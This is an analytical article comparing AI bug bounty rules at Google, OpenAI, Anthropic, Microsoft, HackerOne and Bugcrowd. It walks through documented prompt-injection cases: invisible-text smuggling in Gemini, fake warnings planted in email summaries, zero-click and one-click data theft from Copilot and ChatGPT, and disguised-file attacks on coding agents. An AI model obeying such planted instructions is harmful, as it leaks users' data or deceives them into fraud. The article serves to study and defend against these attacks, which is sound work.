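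Applied to an agent, this test would distinguish between two approvals that look alike in a log. If the dialog says the agent will email the user's accountant but the message goes to a stranger, a prudent user has been deceived. If the dialog correctly names the stranger and the user approves without reading it, the user has not been prudent. The guidance covers browser displays in general, so a reward panel need not follow it for agents, but it is the most developed explanation in Google's rules of when the vendor is also responsible for a user's mistake.

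It is unclear whether a misleading AI summary in Chrome counts as a security issue. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site, the browser's security guidance classes strange or incorrect AI answers as "unexpected AI behavior", which is not a security issue, but a website forcing Chrome's AI to do something it shouldn't is. A web page that plants a false bank warning in its own AI summary fits both descriptions. Even if Google accepted it as a security issue, the researcher would still have to match it to one of the three results that earn money, and only a bypassed safeguard looks possible.

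### OpenAI's bounty for safety flaws

To address the same problem, OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026, alongside its existing security programme. The new programme covers issues that pose meaningful risks of abuse or harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability", which is close to Google's idea of an abuse risk. Flaws that let someone reach data or functions beyond their permissions still belong in the security programme. The two teams triage reports together and can move reports between programmes, so a researcher who picks the wrong one need not lose her claim.

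OpenAI's main category for this topic is third-party prompt injection. It covers an attacker's text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. OpenAI lists its browser, ChatGPT Agent and "similar agentic products", so a chatbot that only summarises text might not qualify. The category also covers risks from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Another category covers other potentially harmful actions by an agent if the researcher can show plausible and material harm.

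The announcement doesn't mention clicks or user approval, and it sets no lower grade for attacks that need them. It also doesn't list reward amounts, so OpenAI could still pay less for a one-click attack.

### A hijack that works half the time

OpenAI requires a hijack to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so the threshold spares staff from chasing a result they may never see again. Brown and Jaycox described this problem at Google, where staff who fail to reproduce a report can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the flaw appears "about once every hundred times".

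A triager must run a test 299 times to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that appears in 1% of attempts, but only five times if the flaw appears in half of them.

The threshold seems to apply to the agent's behavior, not the victim's. A researcher who tests a one-click attack on herself clicks every time, so her success rate depends only on how often the agent produces the link. If OpenAI also counted the victim's reluctance, hardly any such attack would pass. If a hijack works half the time and the victim clicks one link in fifty, the attack succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

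A 50% rule still excludes some attacks that would be useful to an attacker. Someone who emails 1,000 people a hijack that works on one agent in ten can expect to take over about 100 agents, but OpenAI would not have to pay for a report of that hijack.

The announcement also doesn't specify how many attempts a researcher must make, and with few attempts, luck has a large effect on the result. If OpenAI ran an attack ten times and required at least five successes, a hijack that really works 40% of the time would pass about 37% of the time, and one that really works 60% of the time would fail about 17% of the time. A researcher whose attack is close to the threshold would therefore benefit from submitting a long series of tests.

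### Direct paths to harm

OpenAI decides case by case whether to reward flaws outside its listed categories, and may do so only if they both "facilitate direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Of the three companies' rules, this clause offers the best chance of a reward for reporting an attack that works through a false belief.

On the first half, OpenAI could argue that the path from a false warning to an emptied bank account is not direct, because the user has to believe the warning, call the number and hand over her details. The researcher could reply that the assistant presented the false warning as its own, and that a worried customer would naturally take each later step. The rule doesn't specify how many steps a direct path may have.

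The demand for a discrete fix is probably harder to meet, because making a model less gullible is a research programme. A report has a better chance if it identifies one thing to repair, such as the assistant reading text that the email program hides from the user. OpenAI could then remove hidden text before it reaches the model. The same false warning in visible text would do similar harm but offer no such repair, so reports of two attacks with the same victim and the same loss could receive different answers.

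OpenAI, like Google, excludes jailbreaks from its public programme. It also excludes general breaches of its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as getting a model to use rude language. It occasionally runs private bounties for some serious kinds of harmful content, including biological risks, and invites researchers to apply.

### Anthropic's jailbreak bounties

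Anthropic has paid for the jailbreaks that Google and OpenAI leave out of their public programmes. In August 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many topics. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that defeated its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, so these offers needed no rule on how a victim's click or approval affects the reward. Anthropic accepts reports of security flaws in its products under separate terms, which the comparison below does not cover.

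### Four endings under these rules

The table applies the rules to the four endings of the hostile email, assuming that the programme covers the product. "Undecided" means that the wording of the rules supports more than one answer.

| Ending | Google's AI programme (2025) | Chrome's agent rules (2025) | OpenAI's safety bounty (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unasked sending | Eligible, up to $15,000 | Eligible, up to $20,000 | Eligible if it works at least half the time |
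| The click | Undecided; probably eligible, since she did not approve the leak | Undecided; probably eligible if the link hid what it would send | Undecided; probably eligible at the same threshold |
| The belief | Not eligible | Undecided; probably not eligible | Undecided; case by case |
| The approval | Not eligible for a leak she approved; undecided for a changed account | Not eligible if she had an effective choice; undecided if the dialog misled her | Undecided |

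An attack that ends with an approval dialog is hard to classify under OpenAI's rule. The hostile text already controls the agent when it proposes the attacker's action, which fits the rule's wording about a hijacked agent. But the agent does nothing harmful unless the user approves, so OpenAI could also treat the outcome as the user's decision.

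## A survey of 264 AI vendors' policies and the bounty platforms' defaults

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have unusually detailed rules. Most companies that sell AI products have published much less, and more than a third offer no way to report a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) surveys the policies of 264 such companies. The researchers, from the University of Edinburgh, posted the study in September 2025 and published the final version at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026.

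### How the survey worked

The team took its list of companies from Gartner, a market-research firm whose product lists businesses use when buying software. It used nine AI categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. It left out companies that only put a chatbot on their website or sell AI consulting. The team then searched bounty platforms, search engines and each company's own site for the company's policy.

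The survey found policies for 168 of the 264 vendors. For the other 96 (36%), it found no reporting channel, not even a security email address. About 40% of the 264 ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports under a written policy but did not pay for them, and the remaining 8% gave little more than a contact address.

Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws or AI products in their policies. The team searched these policies for AI terms and divided the relevant text into 422 passages. Two members independently classified 100 passages chosen at random, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.816. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

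κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.816 is high. One member then classified the other 322 passages alone. The kappa is good evidence that the categories were clear, but it doesn't rule out mistakes about individual policies.

The team also compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and 2025. The first came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, and at least twenty did so in 2024. The study dates Asana's acceptance of prompt injection to 2020, which is surprisingly early because the attack became widely known only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

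### What the policies accept

Piao and colleagues counted 140 cases in which a policy placed a type of AI flaw in or out of scope. Policies accepted the flaw in 94 cases and excluded it in 46. These are the types most relevant to attacks that involve a user:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
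| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors most often accepted flaws defined by the security property they violate, such as access to someone else's data (29 of 32). They accepted 40 of 58 flaws defined by an attack on the model, such as prompt injection, and 25 of 50 flaws that concerned what the AI writes or reveals.

An attack can belong to more than one type. A researcher could report a one-click theft of mail as prompt injection, which four policies exclude, or as unauthorised access to data, which none exclude, so it would help to describe the result first. Piao and colleagues argue that a vendor should pay to fix a leak of sensitive user data whether it comes from prompt injection or an ordinary code flaw. But a vendor could accept that argument about the technical cause and still pay less because the user had to click.

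A false bank warning in a summary would probably count as harmful output, which the travel company Priceline defines to include "misleading responses". Vendors are almost evenly split on whether to accept reports of harmful output. But the category also includes offensive text, so a vendor that accepts such reports might still refuse to pay for one about a false bank warning.

Only 14 policies either accept or reject reports of prompt injection. If two of the ten that accept them rejected them instead, the share accepting them would fall from 71% to 57%.

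Rewards varied less than scope. Of 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same rates as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

### The reasons vendors give

Some vendors explained why they exclude certain AI flaws:

| Reason | Vendors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrable impact | 8 | Asana: "no measurable security impact" |
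| Expected behaviour | 7 | Skyscanner: "acceptable behavior from LLM models" |
| Not reproducible | 5 | Meta: "cannot consistently be reproduced" |
| Low risk | 4 | GitHub accepts the risk as a trade-off with usability |
| Not patchable | 2 | OpenAI: "cannot be fixed directly" |

None of the reasons is that the victim must do something, but the first and fourth could cover such cases. A triager who thinks the user caused her own loss may say the flaw had no demonstrable impact, and one who doubts that anyone would click may call it low-risk. GitHub already reasons this way about misleading look-alike characters. The OpenAI entry is partly out of date because OpenAI opened its safety bounty after the team collected the data.

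The policies exclude much of what the public hears about. Piao and colleagues compared them with 320 reported AI incidents and found that discrimination, toxicity and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The 41% figure isn't a share of attacks, because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage and includes AI systems' ordinary mistakes. The team asks vendors to provide a way to submit these reports and to track the trends, but not to pay for them.

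### What the survey leaves unknown

Nobody knows what share of AI vendors exclude flaws that need a human action. The study's published codebook has no category for user interaction, approval or the deception of users.

The team's method would also have missed many such rules. Microsoft's exclusion of "extensive or unlikely user actions" applies to every report under the Copilot programme, but a search for AI terms could easily miss it because it contains none.

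The closest wording the study quotes is from Amazon, whose policy describes content "susceptible to solicitation and social engineering." Amazon may mean that a person is deceived, or it may mean a jailbreak, in which a user talks the model into producing forbidden content.

Piao and colleagues have published the policies they collected, so another team could search all 168 for rules about users' actions. The team would have to decide how to count a bare exclusion of "social engineering" like Honeycomb's, which may only restrict how researchers test. Many policies would have no exclusions to count, since a list of ineligible flaws appears in 79% of the policies that mention AI but only 41% of the others.

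Even a full count of written policies would not show how vendors decide on individual reports. Cursor, an AI code editor company, has a policy that doesn't mention AI flaws, but it patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. A vendor that lists prompt injection as in scope can still reject a report because the victim had to click. The survey also could not cover the terms of the private bounties that ten of the vendors ran.

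The team classed 46 vendors as proactive, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive, but 96 of the restrictive vendors had no reporting channel and only seven explicitly refused AI reports. Those seven and the 46 proactive vendors add up to 53, five more than the 48 reported to mention AI, and the team doesn't explain the difference.

### HackerOne's default exclusions

Of the 115 vendors that have written nothing about AI, 49 host their policies on a bounty platform. HackerOne and Bugcrowd both let a researcher label her report as an AI flaw, using categories from a list of risks published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. She can't tell from the label whether the vendor will pay. If the vendor's policy doesn't mention AI, the platform's default rules may determine whether she is paid.

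HackerOne gives examples of the "unlikely user interaction" that its default list excludes. Some are far-fetched, such as attacks that users can carry out only against their own accounts. But they also include "content spoofing and text injection issues", in which an attacker gets false text to appear on a trusted page. A false bank warning in an assistant's summary is very similar, so a triager who followed the list would probably close a report of one as invalid unless the researcher showed clear security impact.

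HackerOne is more lenient about ordinary clicks. An open redirect is a flaw that lets an attacker write a link to a trusted site that forwards the visitor elsewhere. In 2024, HackerOne listed open redirects under unlikely user interaction. It now lists them under flaws without demonstrated impact, so the need for a click is no longer the stated objection. It makes an exception if the researcher can show that the redirect leads to something worse.

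The list similarly excludes clickjacking, which tricks a user into pressing a disguised button, only on pages with no sensitive actions. By analogy, a one-click theft of mail should be eligible, because the impact is clear. A misleading approval prompt might be eligible too, if it tricks the user into permitting something sensitive.

"Social engineering attacks" appear under a different heading, for flaws that may require hazardous testing, along with attacks on buildings and attempts to overload a service. That placement suggests the entry is a rule about how researchers test, but everything on the list is ineligible by default, so a triager could also read the entry as a rule about which flaws are eligible.

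Companies can opt out of any of these exclusions. HackerOne tells customers who want reports of something on the list to say so on their programme page, so a company with an email assistant could add a sentence accepting reports of planted warnings.

### HackerOne's advice on AI bounties

HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies that want to run such a programme, grades flaws by what the attacker achieves. It doesn't mention clicks. Its sample reward table includes these cases:

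| Severity | Example | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | An attacker alters the sources an AI system consults, so that every user sees malicious or misleading content | $7,000 |
| High | An injected prompt changes another user's settings | $5,000 |
| Medium | The system reveals sensitive information about another user | $1,500 |
| Low | The system reveals sensitive information only about the current user | $500 |

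Misleading content can therefore earn the highest grade, although the default list excludes text injection. These rules are compatible if reaching every user counts as clear security impact. A false warning in one person's summary would still not qualify, however much money that person lost.

The guide is less consistent about stolen data. It rates a leak of another user's information Medium and a broad leak High, but it also advises companies to pay more for prompt injections that expose private data and rates "High-Impact Prompt Injection" Critical. The theft of one user's mailbox could plausibly get any of these ratings.

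Needing a click can still reduce a flaw's reward if the company uses CVSS, one of the severity standards covered in HackerOne's *Scope & Standards*. GitLab, a software development company and HackerOne customer, uses CVSS. According to its *HackerOne Process*, HackerOne's staff triage a report first, and GitLab's engineers then calculate a CVSS score that determines the severity and the bounty.

Under CVSS 3.1, requiring a user to click can lower a data-theft flaw's severity rating from High to Medium. HackerOne recommends minimum rewards for AI flaws of $2,000 at High and $750 at Medium. A company that used CVSS 3.1 and paid these minimums would pay 62.5% less for such a flaw because of the click, a larger reduction than Microsoft's.

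For safety problems, such as a model producing forbidden content, HackerOne suggests setting "flags". A flag is a bad result that the company defines in advance and pays a fixed amount for, such as $250 for getting a model to generate an image containing blood. This partly answers Google's complaint about duplicate jailbreaks, because the company pays for the result and not the wording. A false security warning in someone else's summary could also be a flag, but HackerOne doesn't suggest it, and gives "harmless hallucinations" as an example of what to leave out of scope.

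### Bugcrowd's grades

Bugcrowd grades flaws on its own severity scale, from P1 (most severe) to P5 (least severe). In the March 2025 version, prompt injection is P1, the same as flaws that let an attacker run code on a company's server (Bugcrowd, 2025). According to the changelog in Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy*, that grade dates to December 2023, when Bugcrowd first added AI flaws. The scale has no lower grade for an injection that needs a click.

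Taken literally, Bugcrowd's P1 grade would apply even to an email that adds a leek soup recipe to a summary. Bugcrowd (2021) describes its grades as a baseline, which a programme's own restrictions or a flaw's unusual impact can change. Because there are no separate entries for trivial and serious injections, or for attacks that need a click, a triager has to judge how serious an injection is and how much the need for a click matters.

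The taxonomy is much more specific about older kinds of flaw. One is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in the victim's browser as if it belonged to a trusted site:

| Flaw | What the victim does | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting, from an ordinary account | Opens a page that contains the code | P2 |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | Follows a link that carries the code | P3 |
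| Open redirect | Follows a link and trusts the site it leads to | P4 |
| Clickjacking on a sensitive action | Presses a disguised button | P4 |
| Self cross-site scripting | Enters the code herself | P5 |

The grades fall partly because the victim has to do more, but also because stored code can affect everyone who opens the page, while an open redirect steals nothing by itself. Still, the three kinds of cross-site scripting are a fair model for prompt injection. An assistant that leaks mail when the user asks for a summary resembles the stored kind. One that leaks it only if the user clicks a link resembles the reflected kind, which is graded one level lower. An attack that requires the user to paste in a stranger's prompt resembles the last row.

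Bugcrowd has revised the taxonomy several times since March 2025, so the AI grades may have changed. *VRT Update (1.18)* added automatic CVSS suggestions for customers that opt in. For those customers, a required user click could lower an injection's CVSS score even if its Bugcrowd baseline remained P1.

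## Disputed reports in which the AI's answer misleads the user

The written rules are least clear about cases where an assistant tells its user something false. Some researchers have published the replies they got from vendors, which partly show how Google and Microsoft decide these cases.

### Invisible text in Gemini

On 18 September 2025, FireTail, which sells security monitoring for AI systems, reported to Google that Gemini, Google's AI assistant, reads text that people cannot see. This method of hiding text, called ASCII smuggling, uses characters that a language model processes but a screen does not display.

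In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, FireTail researcher vict0ni describes a calendar invitation with the visible title "Meeting". Gemini told the invited user that the title was "Meeting. It is optional." The researcher also got Gemini to give a false organiser, description and meeting link. The victim only had to ask Gemini about the event and believe the answer, without accepting the invitation first.

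Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that acting on it "would not make our users less prone to such attacks", according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. Cyber Security News reports that FireTail published its findings after this "no action" response. The response implies that Google paid nothing.

FireTail tried the technique on six assistants. It worked on Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, but not on ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* attributes the difference to input sanitisation, or cleaning text before the model reads it. The comparison suggests that a vendor can block this technique and still offer summaries of mail and calendars. But Google objected that a fix would not help users, and the comparison doesn't show whether it would.

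An earlier case supports Google on this point. Donato Capitella of the security company WithSecure sent an email that made Gemini, when asked to summarise recent mail, offer the user an upgrade and ask her to submit an activation code. The code was actually a secret from another of her emails. Removing invisible characters would not have stopped the attack, because Capitella left his instructions visible. In *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin*, he explains that he did so because someone who relies on Gemini to manage her inbox may never read the email itself.

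Invisible text makes a deception harder to catch. A suspicious user who opened Capitella's email would find the instructions. If she opened FireTail's calendar entry, she would see different details from the ones Gemini gave her, but not the text that caused the difference.

### Which effects needed a deceived person

FireTail described several effects of invisible text, and Google's "only" does not fit all of them:

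| Effect | Evidence from FireTail | Does someone have to be deceived? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini names a false organiser or gives false meeting details | Demonstrated | Yes |
| Gemini gives a false meeting link | Demonstrated | Yes, and she must follow the link |
| A summary of product reviews recommends a fraudulent shop | Described as an example | Yes |
| An assistant connected to an inbox searches it and sends data out | Described as a risk | No |

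Google was right about the calendar demonstrations, because they do no harm until someone believes Gemini's answer. The last effect is different because the assistant itself would send the data.

Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* had already described a test in which invisible instructions in a software task made Jules, Google's coding agent, add unwanted code to a project and run it. Jules's plan was approved automatically. The user had given Jules a routine task and was not misled by anything it told her.

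Embrace The Red, a security blog, reported the underlying weakness to Google on 22 February 2024, and Google accepted it as a valid bug but did not fix it quickly. The blog reported the Jules version in May 2025 and found it still unfixed that August. FireTail reported the weakness a month later, and Google dismissed that report as social engineering. The reviewers may have judged each report by the effect it demonstrated, which is a reasonable way to set a reward but a poor way to decide whether to fix the cause.

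In January 2026, SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reported a vulnerability found by the security company Miggo. When a user asked about her schedule, text planted in a calendar invitation made Gemini copy details of her private meetings into a new event that the attacker could read. Gemini gave her a harmless answer. Google confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it, but the size of any reward is undisclosed.

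Miggo and FireTail each reported an attack that starts with an unsolicited calendar invitation. Google fixed the flaw Miggo reported, which leaked details of the victim's meetings, but declined to act on the one FireTail reported, which gave the victim false information about meetings.

### Whether Google later changed course

Google does not appear to have publicly reversed its decision on FireTail's report. Gemini 3, which Google released two months after the report, was still "exceptional" at interpreting invisible instructions, according to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. That test used Antigravity, a Google coding tool, so it doesn't show how Gemini handled calendar entries at the time.

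In January 2026 FireTail tested a related technique that hides text inside an emoji. Gemini followed the hidden instruction, as did Grok on a second attempt, but ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant did not. FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemini couldn't decipher the hidden words until the researchers explained how, which makes this attack less dangerous than the earlier one. The test does not establish whether the earlier attack still worked.

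Google may have acted on FireTail's findings without changing its classification of the report. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the company reproduces and catalogues attacks that researchers publish elsewhere, as well as those submitted to its bounty. Staff can then block a known pattern with a quick configuration change or use variants of the attack to train the model. If Google handled FireTail's findings this way, it benefited from a report it had declined, but the post mentions neither FireTail nor invisible characters.

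### A false security warning in a summary

Two months before FireTail's report, a researcher used hidden text to put a fake security alert into Gemini's email summaries. The researcher submitted the finding to 0din, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in generative AI. Figueroa (2025) published it in *Phishing For Gemini* on 10 July. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini added a warning that her password had been compromised and gave her a number to call. The harm depended on her calling and giving her details to whoever answered.

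A writer for Startup Daily found that planted prompts could also take effect in the summaries that Gemini generates automatically for longer email threads. In those cases, the user doesn't have to request a summary and only has to believe the warning and act on it.

0din rated the social impact as moderate because the attack "scales via bulk spam but still needs user interaction". 0din has not disclosed whether it paid the researcher.

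Google told Kovacs that it had seen no evidence of attackers using the method (*Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*). It called defence against prompt injection "a continued priority" and said it had safeguards against "harmful or misleading responses", among others. Tom's Guide reports that some of Google's defences were not yet in place at the time. Google's statement did not classify the finding. The researcher took it to 0din, so Google's own reward panel may never have assessed it.

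The defences seem to have helped somewhat. According to IT Brew's *In summary* (2025), Kev Breen of the security company Immersive tried the attack on 15 July and found that it still worked, but Gemini's answer now began with "This email includes a hidden warning in the signature". That wording might alert some users to the fraud, but a worried user might think Gemini had found something important.

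Android Authority reports that Google also listed a protection that removes suspicious links from summaries. That protection would not stop this attack, which needs only a phone number.

Google evidently sees misleading summaries as something to defend against, even though it declined FireTail's report two months later. Its position is consistent if it treats them as a product-quality problem outside its bounty. The fake alert would probably not have qualified as phishing enablement either under the AI programme that opened that October.

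Dennis Xu, an analyst at Gartner, told IT Brew that there are "infinite" ways to include malicious instructions. An attacker could, for example, leave a visible instruction somewhere in a 20-page email. But Google could at least remove hidden text before Gemini reads it, as Figueroa recommends.

### Data theft that needed one click

Microsoft has fixed several flaws in Copilot that required the user to click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024, in which a hostile email made Microsoft 365 Copilot find sensitive information in the user's inbox and place it invisibly in a link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

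In two more recent cases, the user's click started the attack. *Reprompt* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. A link to a genuine Microsoft address could open Copilot with the attacker's instructions already in place, and Copilot then sent out the user's data without the user doing anything more. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026.

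The second case, SearchLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot's search tool for businesses. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reports that one click could expose emails, meeting details, company files and sign-in codes. The usual advice to check a link's address would not have protected the victim, because the address was Microsoft's own.

Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and rated it Critical, one grade above the rating for one-click theft in its AI classification. Microsoft may have used its separate classification for online services, adjusted the grade because the attack was easy to carry out, or decided that the click did not count.

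Sources also disagree on the CVSS severity score for SearchLeak. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* gives a score of 6.5 from both Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue of flaws. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the NVD. A copy of the flaw's record in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists 7.5, with user interaction marked "None".

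Under CVSS 3.1, such a theft scores 7.5 without user interaction and 6.5 with it, so the whole disagreement could come from whether the scorer counted the click.

Varonis does not say what Microsoft paid, if anything. The Critical rating should have made the flaw eligible for a bounty, whereas a flaw rated Important might have earned nothing.

### EchoLeak, a theft that needed no click

EchoLeak is the best-known zero-click attack on an AI assistant. Aim Security found that an email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot collect data from elsewhere in the user's account and send it to the attacker. The company reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, according to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025).

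TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw Critical, described it as "AI command injection" and fixed it without customers having to do anything. Any payment to Aim Security is undisclosed.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3, while the NVD gave it 7.5. Both recorded that the attack needed no user interaction, so the 1.8-point difference came from other factors. The click in SearchLeak made a difference of only one point, so a researcher's score can depend more on who assigns it than on whether the victim has to click.

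In a similar attack called ShadowLeak, hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's research agent send private inbox data to an outside address. A researcher reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The 0din attack also relied on hidden text in an email, but there the assistant showed the user the attacker's message and did not send the attacker any data.

### Where the vendors drew the line

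| Case | What the user had to do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Capitella's false upgrade (Gemini, 2024) | Believe a message and submit a disguised secret | Google called it an abuse risk and declined to fix it for the time being |
| 0din's false warning (Gemini, 2025) | Believe the warning and call a number | Google pointed to its general defences |
| FireTail's false meeting details (Gemini, 2025) | Believe the details and act on them | Google took no action |
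| Miggo's calendar leak (Gemini, 2026) | Ask about her schedule | Google confirmed and fixed it |
| Reprompt (Copilot, 2026) | Click a link | Microsoft fixed it |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2026) | Click a link | Microsoft rated it Critical and fixed it |
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025) | Nothing beyond ordinary use | Microsoft rated it Critical and fixed it |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT, 2025) | Nothing beyond ordinary use | OpenAI fixed it |

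In these cases, vendors accepted the reports even though the attacks required a click. They fixed flaws in which the assistant or the browser leaked the user's data. Google was reluctant when the user had to believe a false statement and then take the harmful action herself.

Capitella's case makes this distinction look weak. Gemini searched the user's mail for a secret on the attacker's behalf, disguised it and prompted her to submit it. SearchLeak could expose the same kind of secret. In both cases the assistant carried out most of the attack, but Capitella's attack also needed the user to act. When he reported it in May 2024, Google was already blocking his attempts to steal data through links and automatically loaded images, but it had left open the route that depended on persuading the user.

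All three reports of false statements concern Google, so the table can't show whether Microsoft would have treated them any better. Microsoft's written rules on content-related issues suggest it would not. The best direct evidence is Google's different treatment of the Miggo and FireTail reports, but those two findings differed in more than whether the user was deceived.

### Why public cases are a skewed sample

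Researchers have more reason to publish a refusal than a routine acceptance. FireTail published its findings after Google declined to act. If Google had paid for the report and quietly removed the characters, FireTail would have had much less to write about. Google publishes only reports of flaws it has fixed, so outsiders learn about its refusals mostly from the researchers.

Selective publication can make vendors seem to refuse far more reports than they do. Suppose a vendor accepts 90 of 100 reports about misleading answers. If researchers publish three of the accepted reports and eight of the ten refusals, the acceptance rate among public cases is 27%, while the true rate is 90%. These numbers are invented, and only the vendors have the real ones.

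Serious data-theft flaws such as EchoLeak attract attention even when the vendor accepts the report immediately. Minor flaws that the vendor accepted, such as a misleading summary that earned a few hundred dollars, are the least likely to become public. Without those cases, vendors would appear to distinguish between data theft and deception more sharply than they do.

Commercial interests and headlines also affect the sample. FireTail and Varonis both sell security products and advertise them alongside their findings. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) says in its headline that the flaw "could send your sensitive info to a stranger". FireTail had described that effect as a risk, but its demonstration produced the false meeting details.

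## Disputed reports in which the user approves an agent's action

A vendor has a stronger case for blaming the user if she pressed a button that allowed the attacker's action. Most public disputes about such reports concern coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, often in projects that strangers wrote. These agents usually require consent at two points. When the developer first opens a project, she is asked once whether she trusts the folder, which lets the agent rely on its contents. Later, the agent may show an approval prompt before a particular action, such as editing a file. Vendors disagree about how much responsibility passes to the developer when she consents.

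### Six vendors and a disguised file

The best comparison comes from Wiz, a security company owned by Google, which sent similar reports to six vendors in February and March 2026 and published its findings in July. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a weakness in which a file in a malicious project secretly points to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer, so an agent that appears to edit the project changes the sensitive file instead. An attacker could use this to take over the developer's machine, though ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that anyone has.

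| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the misleading file name, before the change | Fixed |
| Cursor | The same | Fixed |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | The same | Rejected as outside its threat model |
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button, after the change | Fixed |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons, after the change | Acknowledged, no fix yet |
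| Augment | No prompt at all | Acknowledged, no fix yet |

Amazon, Google and Cursor each took about 12 to 14 weeks to release a fix. Anthropic rejected its report within a day. Cognition, the company behind Windsurf, took almost four months to acknowledge receiving its report.

Wiz points out that most of the vendors treated the finding as a vulnerability. That majority is less significant than it seems, because only Google, Cursor and Anthropic could have argued that the user had approved the change. Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file before she could refuse, and Augment never asked her. Two of the three vendors that could have made the argument fixed the flaw anyway.

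Cursor's case may not belong in that comparison either. Wiz describes a user who clicks "Accept" on a misleading prompt. But NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, the public record of the flaw, describes an agent that writes outside the project without approval and needs only an ordinary request from the user. It rates the severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists user interaction as "None". If the record is accurate, Cursor fixed a flaw that bypassed consent, and Anthropic would probably have accepted a report of it too. That would leave Google's Antigravity as the only clear example of a vendor fixing what Anthropic rejected, and Google owns Wiz, which made the comparison.

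### The warning that came nine days earlier

Anthropic closed Wiz's report as Informative on 15 February. It said the scenario fell outside Claude Code's threat model because the user had confirmed that she trusted the folder and then approved the edit.

Wiz later noticed that newer versions of Claude Code identify disguised files and warn the user before writing to sensitive ones. Wiz asked whether its report had led to the change, but Anthropic declined to comment. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that the refusal had been an automatic reply from its triage system. It said that, after an internal review, it had shipped the warning on 5 February, nine days before Wiz submitted the report.

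On that account, Wiz's report did not cause the change. But Anthropic says it added the new warning in version 2.1.32, and Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as the one it tested. In Wiz's test, the prompt named only the harmless file. The warning may not have covered that case, or one of the version numbers may be wrong. Neither company has explained the discrepancy.

Anthropic's staff evidently thought the missing information was worth showing to users, but its triage team didn't consider the omission a vulnerability. A company may improve a safeguard without agreeing to pay for every gap in it, so researchers can't tell much from a rejection about whether the product will change.

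### A second test of six vendors

Another comparison shows the same gap between a vendor's classification and its product. Utevsky (2026), in *SymJack*, describes an attack in which the user approves what looks like a harmless file copy but actually overwrites the agent's own settings. Utevsky works for Adversa AI, a security company, which reported the attack to six vendors:

- Anthropic rejected the report as out of scope.
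- Google declined it, on the grounds that a user who opens a malicious project and approves the command is attacking herself.
- OpenAI's programme called the attack theoretical and noted that the user approves the copy.
- Cursor closed the report as a duplicate of an earlier one about disguised files.
- xAI and GitHub had not answered by the time of publication.

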